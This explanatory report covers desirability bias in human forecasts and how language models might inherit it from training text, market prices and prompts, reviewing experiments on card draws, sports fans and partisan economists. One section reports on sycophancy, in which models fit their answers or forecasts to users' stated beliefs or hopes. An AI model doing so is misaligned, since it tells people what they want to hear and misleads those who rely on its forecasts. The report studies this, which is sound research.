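# Motivated belief in human forecasts and what language models learn from it

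## Motivated belief, forecasts and the routes into a language model

Motivated belief is belief that leans toward what a person would like to be true. Forecasts are prone to it because nobody can check them when they are made, and forecasters often care about the result, as when an investor already owns the share or a voter already has a candidate. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and a good deal of it contains predictions. This writing can include analysts' reports, market commentary, campaign journalism and the archives of forecasting websites. If those predictions lean toward the outcomes their writers hoped for, a model that learns from them may come to lean the same way and pass that bias on to people who rely on its forecasts.

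### Wishful thinking and what resembles it

Psychologists call wishful thinking about the future *desirability bias*. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) defines it as a causal effect in which wanting an outcome makes a person judge it more likely, and dreading it makes them judge it less likely. To demonstrate the bias, an experimenter has to change how much people want an outcome while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether their forecasts change. In the classic experiment, participants learn what share of the cards in a deck is marked and whether a marked card will win or lose them money, then predict whether the next card will be marked. The deck is the same in both conditions, so a difference in the predictions has to come from the stake. There are fewer such experiments, and their results are more mixed, than the popularity of the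 idea suggests.

Much of what people cite as wishful thinking is only *overoptimism*, which means forecasting good outcomes more often than they occur, whatever the cause. A person may underestimate the risk of a disease because nobody has explained what makes people vulnerable to it. A roulette player may expect a number because it seems due. Some people give high probabilities too often, for welcome and unwelcome events alike. Desirability bias is another possible cause, but an overoptimistic record alone isn't enough to identify it.

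Even a strong correlation between preference and expectation is no better as proof. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope may have driven those expectations, but what voters had heard about a candidate could also have shaped both their liking and their forecast, and some voters may have come to prefer the man they already thought would win. Statistical controls are of limited help. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that a researcher would need to control for what people know as well as how much they know, since a voter who has learned that a candidate is thoughtful and one who has learned that the candidate is impetuous may be equally well informed.

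Desirability bias is a special case of *motivated reasoning*. People who do badly on a test rate the test as less valid, and they find a research claim less convincing when it implies something bad for them. The evidence for effects of this kind is strong, but Krizan and Windschitl caution against assuming that forecasts work the same way, because a forecast is usually checked against what happens. Someone who expects to be proved right or wrong has a reason to restrain their optimism, and may even lower their expectations to soften a disappointment or to avoid jinxing the result. By the same reasoning, wishes should affect a columnist's remark about a bright future, which nobody will ever score, more than they affect a dated probability. Most predictions in ordinary text are like the columnist's remark.

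The psychologists also limit the term to outcomes that the forecaster cannot affect. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so the runner's higher expectation of winning is partly justified. A chief executive's forecast of the company's own sales falls at least partly outside the definition for the same reason.

A *strategic forecast* is a published forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes, because of pay, career or influence. It can also look like motivated belief, but the forecaster's beliefs need not be biased. It matters here because so many published forecasts come from people with such incentives.

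Suppose a football club has an even chance of winning on Saturday, and three people put the chance at 70%. One is a fan, one is the club's paid spokesman, who privately thinks 50%, and one is a stranger who hasn't heard that the best striker is injured. Telling the stranger about the injury would correct the stranger's forecast. The fan probably knows about it already, so it would help more to also ask supporters of the other side, or people who support neither. The spokesman already has the right belief and needs only a reason to state it, such as anonymity or a payment for accuracy. Subtracting 20 points would correct all three forecasts for this match, but not for every match. The fan's bias would make a forecast for a hated rival too low, and the stranger's next error could go either way, depending on what news the stranger had missed. These differences don't show in a collection of text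 where all three people have simply written 70%.

### Scoring probabilities

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, and a single outcome can prove it wrong only if it was 0% or 100%. Some forecasts come from people who enter a number directly. Others come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. By convention, people read a contract price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

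The convention is a simplification. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which treats crowd prices as a benchmark for models, cites the economist Charles Manski's warning that prices are hard to interpret when traders hold different beliefs. Suppose every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. Each "yes" contract at 60 cents needs a "no" contract at 40 cents to match it, so the market balances when 60% of the money is on "yes". This means 60% of the traders think the chance is above 60%, but the average belief across all traders could lie anywhere from 36% to 84%.

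A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires a long enough record of forecasts. *Signed error* is a cruder measure that shows whether forecasts are too high or too low on average. It is the average of the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *Brier score* averages the squares of these differences, so lower is better, but it does not show the direction of the error.

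Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, and 50 of them happen. The forecast minus the outcome is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the events that happen and 0.6 − 0 = +0.6 for those that don't, so the average signed error is +0.10, or ten points too high. The squared errors, 0.16 and 0.36, average to a Brier score of 0.26. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so a ten-point bias, which could ruin an investment plan, changes the accuracy score by only 0.01.

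Adding a constant lean *t* to forecasts whose average signed error is zero raises the Brier score by *t*², so a lean of ten percentage points adds 0.01 and a lean of five adds 0.0025. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* gives Brier scores as of October 2025 of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. A constant lean would have to be about 14 points to account for that gap by itself. A model that is somewhat better than its rivals at telling likely events from unlikely ones can therefore have a ten-point lean and still score better than they do.

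Average signed error can also miss overoptimism. If a forecaster adds ten percentage points to the probabilities of 50 welcome events and subtracts ten from those of 50 unwelcome ones, the changes average to zero. The usual remedy is to reword every question so that "yes" is the welcome answer before averaging. A positive average then shows overoptimism, but still not its cause.

### How human forecasts get into a model

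According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a language model first learns from large amounts of text which words typically follow which, and fine-tuning then teaches it to respond appropriately to users' requests. The first stage, called pretraining, produces a *base model*, which continues the text it is given. Given the opening of an enthusiastic broker's note, it will tend to write more of the same. *Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

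*Tilt* here means a systematic lean of a model's probabilities toward good or bad outcomes, whatever the cause, so a tilt alone is not evidence of wishful thinking. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports an apparent tilt in existing models, which predicted gains in 69–76% of tasks when 51% of returns were positive. Possible causes include cheerful commentary in the training text, the models having learned that shares rise over the long run, and post-training that favours an upbeat manner. Researchers can check whether desirability plays any part with a *desirability-reversal test*, which holds the evidence fixed and makes the outcome welcome in one version and unwelcome in the other.

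Human forecasts can reach a language model by four routes, and the largest is pretraining text. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next word that a person wrote, so a sentence in which an analyst expects a share to reach $200 is equally good training material whether or not the share ever reached that price. The outcome may also be in the training data, but usually in another document that is not linked to the forecast. Forecasts from the fan, the spokesman and the stranger are all treated the same way, though the spokesman's press release probably appears in more copies.

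Motivated belief can also enter a model through later training, when developers use human judgments as targets. These judgments may be ratings or forecasts. If raters prefer the more hopeful of two answers, the model can learn hopefulness from them even if they have never forecast anything. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) instead uses prices from busy prediction markets as the target, and reports better learning than from final outcomes. It attributes the difference to noise in the outcomes. An event with a 60% chance still ends as a yes or no, so a model learns little from one result, whereas a good price is already close to 60%.

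A model trained on market prices also learns their errors. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a model that learns only from market predictions will hardly surpass the market. By the same argument, it would learn any bias the market has. The paper describes a compromise that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024, which accepted any answer between the market's figure and a point 15 percentage points closer to the real outcome. If the market gave 60% and the event happened, anything from 60% to 75% counted as right. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a model on outcomes instead of human forecasts. They used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, rewarded the model by Brier score, and improved its calibration by 30–40%. However, the model searches the web before it answers, so it can still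 read other people's forecasts.

Human forecasts can also reach a model through the prompt, the text it receives along with the question, and their influence there can be strong and is often useful. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the crowd's estimate as the most powerful single input for questions that have a market. But how a model uses a human forecast also depends on the form of answer it has to give. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models predict American companies' next-quarter earnings per share from a quarterly filing, the companies' financial rankings and a summary of analysts' forecasts. In one version the model gave its own figure, and in the other it gave an adjustment to the analysts' average. Asking for an adjustment raised the share of predictions inside the analysts' range from 41.1%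 to 59.5%, but it also increased the error against the earnings companies later reported. This could happen even if the analysts were not hopeful.

The remaining route is through the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answers to a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment on seven model families in which models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%, after a simple statement of opinion such as "I believe the answer is X".

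A model that changes its answer because the user has supplied a new fact or a good argument is behaving sensibly. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) therefore defines an answer as sycophantic if it would have been different had the user taken the opposite stance on the same content. *BASIL* (2025) applies a related idea to probabilities. It asks a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a prediction from an unspecified third party, then with the same prediction in the user's own voice. Any opinion might count as a little evidence, so the useful comparison is between the third party and the user. These experiments vary what users believe, not what they hope for. When an event is beyond the user's control, a hope such as "I really need this share to recover" is almost no evidence about whether it will happen, so there is little justification for a model to raise its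 forecast in response.

Once a model is trained, some routes are easier to close than others. A user can remove the broker's note from the prompt, or leave out what they hope will happen, and compare the answers. A bias from pretraining text or training targets is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it is present for every question.

### Human forecasts as a ceiling

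Copying people made obvious sense while people forecast better than machines, but that lead has shrunk quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

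*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion on the institute's own benchmark, which mixes questions from prediction platforms with questions generated from data series. Several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, but the comparison extrapolates from superforecaster predictions last collected in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in its client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also cites large leads for the Metaculus professionals, which fits the results up to mid-2025 but not those of 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting firm and so has the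 opposite interest, counted bots in five of the top ten places of Metaculus's summer tournament in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that models could not compete with the best people.

Market prices have been better to learn from, though not everywhere. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) beat the market consensus on ForecastBench, and adding the price to its forecasts did not improve them. On a harder set of questions from more liquid markets, it did slightly worse than the price. But the best blend of the two gave the model about a third of the weight and beat both, which could not have happened if the model had learned only to reproduce the price.

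## How much wishes distort individual forecasts

Whether language models can safely learn from human forecasts depends first on how much wishes distort those forecasts. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary what people want to happen while keeping the information they have the same. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly with packs of cards and small prizes, and the results depend a good deal on how they ask for the forecast.

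### Marked cards

In the marked-card experiment, participants predict draws from many packs. Some rounds use the same proportion of marked cards but opposite stakes. With three marked cards in ten, for example, drawing a marked card is good for the participant in one round and bad in another. Someone who ignored the stake would predict a marked card equally often in both.

In their 2007 review, Krizan and Windschitl trace the design to a study of children that Marks published in 1951. When only one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The effect is smaller in adults. When Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953, 61% across all the packs expected a marked card when it would win them points, and 48% did when it would lose them points.

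Reviewers compare such results using the *odds ratio*. The odds are the share of people who say yes divided by the share who say no, so Irwin's students had odds of 61/39, or 1.56, when the card was welcome and 48/52, or 0.92, when it was unwelcome. Dividing 1.56 by 0.92 gives an odds ratio of 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the stake made no difference. Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults (841 people) who had made yes-or-no predictions in games of chance, and found an odds ratio of 2.26, about what would result if 60% predicted the card when it was welcome and 40% when it was unwelcome. By the usual rule of thumb, 1.4 is a small effect, 2.5 a medium one and 4.3 a large one.

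Other experimenters asked for a probability or a rating of confidence. *g* measures the effect on these answers. It is the difference between the average answers in the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a *g* of 0.20 is a difference of four points. For games of chance, the pooled *g* was 0.01, from nine samples and 286 people, with a margin of error of about two points either way, assuming the same standard deviation. About half of the individual results leaned toward pessimism.

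That zero may not apply to most forecasts. A participant who knows that five cards in ten are marked can simply report a 50% chance, but most forecasters have no such number to rely on. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments that manipulated desire in more natural settings, and five of them reported enough detail to pool. The pooled effect was a *g* of 0.20, from 409 people. The other two experiments found no effect, so the true average is probably a little lower.

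Results varied widely between studies. Price randomly divided people into two darts teams, and each team rated its own chances between 3 and 10 points higher than its opponents rated them. Klein promised participants $15 if a particular contestant won a guessing competition. The promise raised their estimates only when they had already seen that contestant win a round. Bar-Hillel and Budescu gave people lottery tickets that would pay either if the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points in a week or if it didn't, and found no effect on the probabilities people gave. They had also offered $20 for the most accurate answers, which may have reduced any bias.

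In one experiment, Krizan and Windschitl gave students a financial interest in a teammate's success at a quiz. The students were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music, and the two errors cancelled out. One explanation is that wanting a side to win focuses people's attention on it, so they give its weaknesses as much weight as its strengths and overlook the opponent's. An average bias near zero is therefore weak evidence that wishes did not influence individual answers.

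### Hopeful guesses

Hope changes what people predict but has little effect on the probabilities they give. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) propose an explanation they call the biased-guessing account: people mostly judge the evidence realistically, but when they have to guess, they guess in the direction they want. If five of ten cards are marked, the evidence favors neither prediction. Even if only four are marked, a marked card turns up often enough that someone who wants one may feel free to predict it.

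They compared it with three other explanations. Experimenters who knew the stakes might have given hints through their tone of voice. Hope might make the evidence itself look stronger. Or people might demand less evidence before predicting something they want.

The bias persisted when a computer showed the stakes only to the participant, to exclude hints. A critical card was worth plus one dollar, nothing or minus one dollar regardless of the participant's prediction, and each correct prediction earned 25 cents. The researchers then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Some participants would gain a dollar if the whale was the right answer. Vague memories about whales are much easier to distort than a count of cards, so if hope made the evidence seem stronger or led people to require less of it, trivia should have shown at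 least as much bias. It showed very little, except on questions so hard that people could only guess, such as whether Paris got its police force in 1667 or 1676.

| Task | Outcome worth +$1 | Outcome worth $0 | Outcome worth −$1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next card | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Predict the answer to an ordinary trivia question | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| Predict the answer to a nearly unanswerable one | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
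| Name a card already drawn but still hidden | 72.3% | 48.2% | 37.7% |
| Rate the chances for such a card on a sliding scale | 52.8 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

The last row of the table gives the average position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other rows give the share of rounds in which people chose the critical option. For hidden cards, the stake moved choices by almost 35 points and ratings by 5. In another experiment, 44 students gave both a statistical assessment and a hunch for every draw, and the stakes affected only the hunches.

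The experiments were small, with 15 to 54 people each. The five-point gap in the ratings narrowly missed statistical significance with about two dozen participants, so a real effect of that size is quite possible. The difference between ordinary and nearly unanswerable questions could also be due to chance.

If people feel free to guess hopefully whenever luck is involved, as the account holds, more luck should mean more bias. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested this in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, partly by racing toy cars down a sloping board, on either smooth tracks or tracks with bumps and posts. Across six studies, adding randomness made no consistent difference to the bias. The bias was larger when the evidence for the two outcomes was about equally strong, which the account also predicts. When judging how biased a set of forecasts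 might be, the balance of evidence is therefore a better guide than the role of chance.

### "Will win" and "is more likely to win"

In the card experiments, people who gave predictions chose between two buttons, while people who gave likelihoods usually answered on a scale. The scale alone might have made the likelihood judgments less biased. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues removed that difference and replaced the cards with real contests that had no stated odds.

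Park and colleagues showed 269 students about six minutes of a college basketball game. A coin toss had assigned each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped ten seconds before the end, with the white team one point behind and holding the ball. Among students asked which team would win, 75.4% named their own. Among those asked which team was more likely to win, 48.9% did, close to the half expected without bias. The two questions are logically equivalent, so Park and colleagues conclude that the wording caused the difference, because "will win" leaves room for a hunch and "more likely" directs people to the evidence. When they asked other people which question sounded more like a request for a hunch, the answers favored "will win", but only modestly.

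A second contest gave a less clear result. Students followed an obstacle race in which one runner kept a narrow lead over another, and those whose runner lost would have to write about a time they had lost something. Of the students who made predictions, 82.4% picked their own runner, compared with 67.6% of those who chose which runner was more likely to win and 64.7% of those who answered that same question on a six-point scale.

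Nearly all of the gap came from students whose runner was trailing. Of these, 82.3% predicted he would win, but at most 44.2% favoured him when judging likelihoods. Students whose runner was leading picked him about 84% of the time whatever the question, since hope and evidence both pointed to him.

The likelihood answers in the race were still biased, but less so. The researchers also asked for numerical percentages later in the session, and these favoured the student's own runner in the race, but not the student's preferred team in the basketball game. The students had already made a forecast by then, which may have influenced the percentages. Even so, it would be unsafe to assume that stated percentages are unaffected by wishes.

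Specialists' predictions can also contradict their own probability estimates. Park and colleagues cite a study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%. Hope is one of several possible reasons for this.

In a collection of forecasts, the writer's wishes should therefore influence "X will win" more than "X has a 55% chance". A sentence such as "X is more likely to win" belongs with the percentages, even though it contains no number. The extra influence should appear mainly in predictions that go against the evidence. An archive of flat predictions can therefore look sound for a long time if its writers mostly back favourites, because they would have made the same predictions without any bias. These conclusions extrapolate from students answering a question to pundits writing a column, who have their own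 reasons to sound certain.

### A season of football predictions

In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) objected that a laboratory prize such as a candy bar may be too small to arouse much hope, so they studied people who already cared a great deal. Before each week of the 2008 National Football League season, they asked American football fans to predict the winner and the winning margin of every game. They recruited roughly equal numbers of supporters for each of the 32 teams and analyzed the responses of the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys.

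In the first week, fans picked their favourite team to win 77% of the time. This fell to 63% in the middle of the season and rose to about 70% by the end. They picked other teams about half the time, as an unbiased group should. Overall, a fan was 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after controlling for the bookmakers' forecast, team quality, home advantage, and how much the fan knew and watched.

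Over the season, the fans' predictions for their own team's games tracked the results more closely, and they improved more than their predictions for other teams' games. The fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but they still picked it too often. A forecaster's accuracy can therefore rise with experience while their bias stays the same.

Researchers can't assign people a favourite team at random, so Massey and colleagues looked for other evidence that desire biased predictions. Fans' predictions also favoured teams they merely liked. Half of the fans rated each week how badly they wanted their team to win, and they were more likely to pick it in the weeks when they wanted it more. But they gave this rating after making the prediction, so forecasting a win may well have made them want it more. The bias was also largest when bookmakers expected a close game, which fits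 the results with cards and toy cars.

One objection is that loyal fans might have picked their team without believing it would win. The researchers tried to prevent this by paying for accuracy. Each fan earned $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and the week's best forecaster won a $50 gift card. For most fans, this was a weak incentive. With up to 16 games in a week, being off by an extra eight points on their favourite team's game would cost them about 12 cents. In a later study, published in 2012, Simmons and Massey offered fans as much as $50 for accuracy, and the fans were still too optimistic about their team, which somewhat weakens the objection.

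The size of the effect is also easy to overstate. Massey and colleagues write that events with a 50% chance became 70% likely in the eyes of fans, but the 70% is the share of fans who picked their team to win. A fan whose private estimate rises from 48% to 52% switches picks, so in close games a small shift in belief can produce a large shift in picks. The study gives strong evidence that fans' yes-or-no predictions lean persistently toward their own team, but much weaker evidence about the probabilities they would have stated.

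### Shocks, losses and gains

Economists looking for wishful thinking in the laboratory have had mixed results. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the attempts. An unpublished 2011 experiment by Mayraz found the bias, and larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce it. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) could not replicate the finding and saw apparent pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in one task out of three, and Barron saw no sign that people gave good news about their chances of a prize more weight than bad news.

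Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found more promising evidence, though it may not reflect wishful thinking. They paid participants to predict a pattern before it appeared and then to identify it, and the identifications leaned toward the predictions. A wish to be right would explain this, but so would cognitive consistency, the tendency to stand by what one has already said. The lean also appeared in a control condition where the researchers had weakened the reasons for wishful thinking, which supports the consistency explanation. When people publish a forecast and later update it, consistency could likewise keep the update close to the original.

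Engelmann and colleagues noticed that nearly all the laboratory studies had offered people something to win, while the striking examples from ordinary life, such as avoiding a medical test, involve something to fear. In their first experiment, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for less than a sixth of a second, and participants had to say whether it leaned left or right. One direction carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. The answer did not affect the chance of a shock, and a correct answer could earn money, so participants had every reason to report the pattern as accurately as possible. A wishful participant would tend to identify the harmless pattern correctly more often than the threatening one.

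Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns and 68.6% of the threatening ones. Three further experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the visual task. Across all four experiments, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 points. The gap in individual experiments ranged from about 4 to about 17 points. In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and their confidence shifted about as much as their answers. This challenges the sceptics more seriously than the football study does, because hopeful guessing alone would not explain it.

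Ambiguity made the bias worse in all four experiments. With shocks, the gap was 2.4 points for the clearest patterns and about 8 for the hardest. When the researchers raised the pay for accuracy, by as much as 200-fold, people took longer over their answers and said they concentrated harder, but in three of the experiments they became neither more accurate nor less wishful.

In the fourth experiment, people judged whether a field of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, and had time to count. The higher bonus did reduce wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Pay seems to help when more effort can produce clearer evidence. This is true for a forecaster who could settle a question by reading a company's accounts, but not for one who has read everything available and still has to guess the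 result of a close election.

A fifth experiment, with 600 of the 1,714 participants, compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time, so both groups expected to finish with the same amount. The threat of a loss produced about 14 points of wishful thinking, while the prospect of a gain produced about 5 points of apparent pessimism. Some of that pessimism may have been insurance, since a person who reports that the winning pattern did not appear collects the accuracy bonus when there is no gain. The pessimism was smaller and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving.

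The card results suggest that possible gains matter as well as threats. In the 2010 experiment by Windschitl and colleagues, the chance of winning a dollar moved predictions at least as much as the risk of losing one, and the basketball students were hoping for a candy bar. The findings may differ because hope of a gain mostly sways guesses, while fear can also change what people believe they have seen.

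Engelmann and colleagues asked participants to identify something already on the screen, not to forecast. Whether the event has already happened may not matter much, since people were just as biased about cards already drawn as about cards still to come. But judging something glimpsed for a fraction of a second is very different from making a considered forecast based on months of news.

### Where to expect the bias in a set of forecasts

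Guessing doesn't explain all the evidence for wishful thinking. The threat of a shock changed people's confidence as well as their answers, and students with a runner in the race gave likelihoods that favoured him. Sceptics are right, however, that the large and repeatable effects are in yes-or-no predictions, that many of those predictions are partly guesses, and that the older evidence on stated probabilities is thin. Wishful guesses are also harmful in a language model's training text, because the text doesn't show that the writer was guessing.

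Anyone assessing human forecasts should worry most about predictions of close contests made without a probability by people who favor one side or have something to lose. Irwin's students were 13 percentage points more likely to predict a marked card when they wanted it than when they wanted to avoid it, and the difference was about 35 points for the hidden cards. The share of students predicting a given winner differed between those assigned to opposite sides by about 50 points in the basketball game and about 65 in the obstacle race. Stated probabilities need a smaller correction. If forecasts typically differ by 20 points, the pooled estimate from natural settings would be about four points, and the darts teams differed by between 3 and 10. Those figures come from students with minor stakes, and the direction of any correction has to depend on which outcome each forecaster wanted.

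It is therefore useful to record a forecast's exact wording, how evenly balanced the evidence was at the time, who made the forecast, and what they stood to gain or lose. The forecaster's identity is useful because Engelmann and colleagues found a correlation of around 0.5 between each person's bias in one half of the trials and their bias in the other half, so someone who has leaned toward good news before will probably do so again. These details are worth checking even when forecasters are paid for accuracy or have a long history of feedback. Two separate questions are whether professionals such as economists with party loyalties lean the same way, and how much of the bias remains when a market combines many people's bets.

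## Checking professional forecasts and market commentary

Economists and stock analysts forecast for a living, and anyone can compare their published numbers with the results, which ought to leave less room for wishful thinking than a card game does. But they also have employers, clients and reputations, which give them reasons to publish strategic forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from comparing predictions of the same thing by forecasters with different loyalties or incentives.

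Such a comparison can show that one group's forecasts lean in one direction, but explaining the lean is harder because its possible causes often change together in real data. A lean caused by what forecasters want should reverse when they want the opposite outcome. One caused by incentives should depend on who will read the forecast, and one caused by different information or theories should shrink as evidence accumulates.

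### Economists and the president's party

The *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists at banks, consultancies and universities has run since the 1980s and, unlike most such surveys, names the economist behind each forecast. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) used the names to identify the economists' politics. An earlier version, presented under the same title (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023), explained the method. The researchers searched federal records of political donations, state voter rolls and the economists' job histories, treating a post in a president's administration as a sign of allegiance. They assigned donors to a party if it received more than 80% of their donations, and dropped people whose records conflicted or who had switched registration. Of 233 forecasters, this left 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans. The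 sample has since grown to more than 300 economists, according to Lakdawala.

The table gives the average forecast of economic growth two quarters ahead, from 1986 to early 2023, in the 2023 version.

| President | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% |

Republican and Democratic forecasters agreed under Democratic presidents, but under Republican presidents the Republicans forecast over 0.4 percentage points more GDP growth. The 2025 version puts the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 points, which Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* describes as 10–15% of average growth. The result did not depend on any one president or on recessions.

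Republicans were also less accurate under Republican presidents. In the 2023 version, their average forecast missed actual growth by 3.16 points in those years, compared with 2.96 for Democrats. Under Democratic presidents, the average misses were 1.39 and 1.33 points, respectively. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because all four American recessions between 1986 and 2023 began under Republican presidents. Slightly more optimistic forecasters would have made larger errors in those years even if their optimism was reasonable at the time.

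The parties did not differ detectably on inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this by how forecasters combine new data with their *priors*, the expectations they held before seeing the data:

forecast = *w* × data + (1 − *w*) × prior

The weight *w* on the data is close to 1 when the data are precise and lower when they are noisy. Suppose the data indicate 2% growth, while a Republican had expected 3.5% and a Democrat 2.5%. If *w* is 0.6, their forecasts are 2.6% and 2.2%, a gap of 0.4 points. If *w* is 0.95, the gap is only 0.05 points. Growth is hard to predict, whereas inflation stayed near 2% for most of the period and the central bank signalled its plans for interest rates. Beliefs about tax cuts may explain the different priors. Kay and colleagues found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate.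 In the university's account, Lakdawala says that Republican economists "genuinely believe tax cuts boost growth more" than Democratic economists do.

This explanation doesn't require anyone to be wishful, but a motivated explanation predicts much of the same pattern. Republicans may want a Republican president to succeed, and hope can influence forecasts more when the data are noisy, just as it had more influence in the laboratory when patterns were ambiguous. The absence of a gap for inflation therefore doesn't favour either explanation. After the pandemic, inflation rose under President Biden, and Republican economists forecast more of it than Democrats did. This doesn't favour either explanation either, because inflation had become harder to predict and was also bad news for a Democratic president. Both explanations can be true if some economists came to believe in tax cuts because their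 party did.

The table is consistent with both explanations, tax cuts and hope. The Democrats' forecasts barely changed with the president, which seems to support the tax-cut explanation because hope should affect both parties. But the same numbers would appear if each side raised its forecasts by 0.1 points under its own president and lowered them by 0.1 under the other side's, while Republicans were always about 0.24 points more optimistic. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know what a neutral economist would have forecast in each period.

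Incentives might also play a part. In a February 2023 draft, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues note that economists answer the survey partly to gain prestige and to market themselves and their employers. A partisan forecaster could also publish an optimistic forecast to help their party's president, since voters tend to reward presidents for a healthy economy.

Better survey questions could separate these possibilities. An economist who believes tax cuts raise growth should raise the forecast when either party cuts taxes, whereas one who is hoping for a Republican success should raise it only when Republicans do. A survey could ask economists to forecast growth with and without a particular tax bill, under a president from each party. To test for incentives, it could also collect the same economists' answers anonymously and compare them with their published forecasts. Tracking each economist over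 time would help too, since an honest prior should change after enough wrong forecasts. But economists stay in the survey for about six years on average, which rarely covers more than one or two changes of president.

Households show a similar split between what they know well and what they don't. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, covers 12 presidential elections since 1980. In its data, Americans' expectations for the economy reversed along party lines when the presidency changed hands, but their expectations for their own finances and jobs did not. The comparison would miss hopes that stay the same whoever is president, such as wanting higher pay, but it does suggest that party loyalty matters less when people have evidence of their own. Partisan bias is therefore more likely in a columnist's view of the national economy than in a shopkeeper's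 forecast of next month's takings.

### Analysts who don't share the chief executive's politics

In *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, Duchin and Lee (2026) used voter rolls to identify the party affiliations of stock analysts and chief executives. They compared analysts from different parties who covered the same company in the same year. When an analyst's party differed from the chief executive's, the analyst's forecasts of earnings per share were up to 10% lower, relative to the median forecast, and the forecast errors were 12–15% larger.

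Several checks suggest that the party mismatch itself matters. Democratic and Republican analysts covered similar companies. There was no gap before a new chief executive arrived, but soon afterwards analysts from the other party issued forecasts about 28% lower. The previous chief executive's party made no difference.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Duchin and Lee measured the gap in standard deviations, it was only about 0.04 for analysts covering the same company, and at most 0.032 when they compared one analyst's forecasts across companies. Percentages can exaggerate disagreements about companies that earn very little, since a one-cent difference is 50% if the median forecast is two cents a share.

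Duchin and Lee also attribute about a third of the variation in forecasts to party, but that share may include differences unrelated to party. The typical company in their data has about two matched analysts a year. If one is a Democrat and the other a Republican, every lasting difference between them counts as a party difference, even if one is just more cautious.

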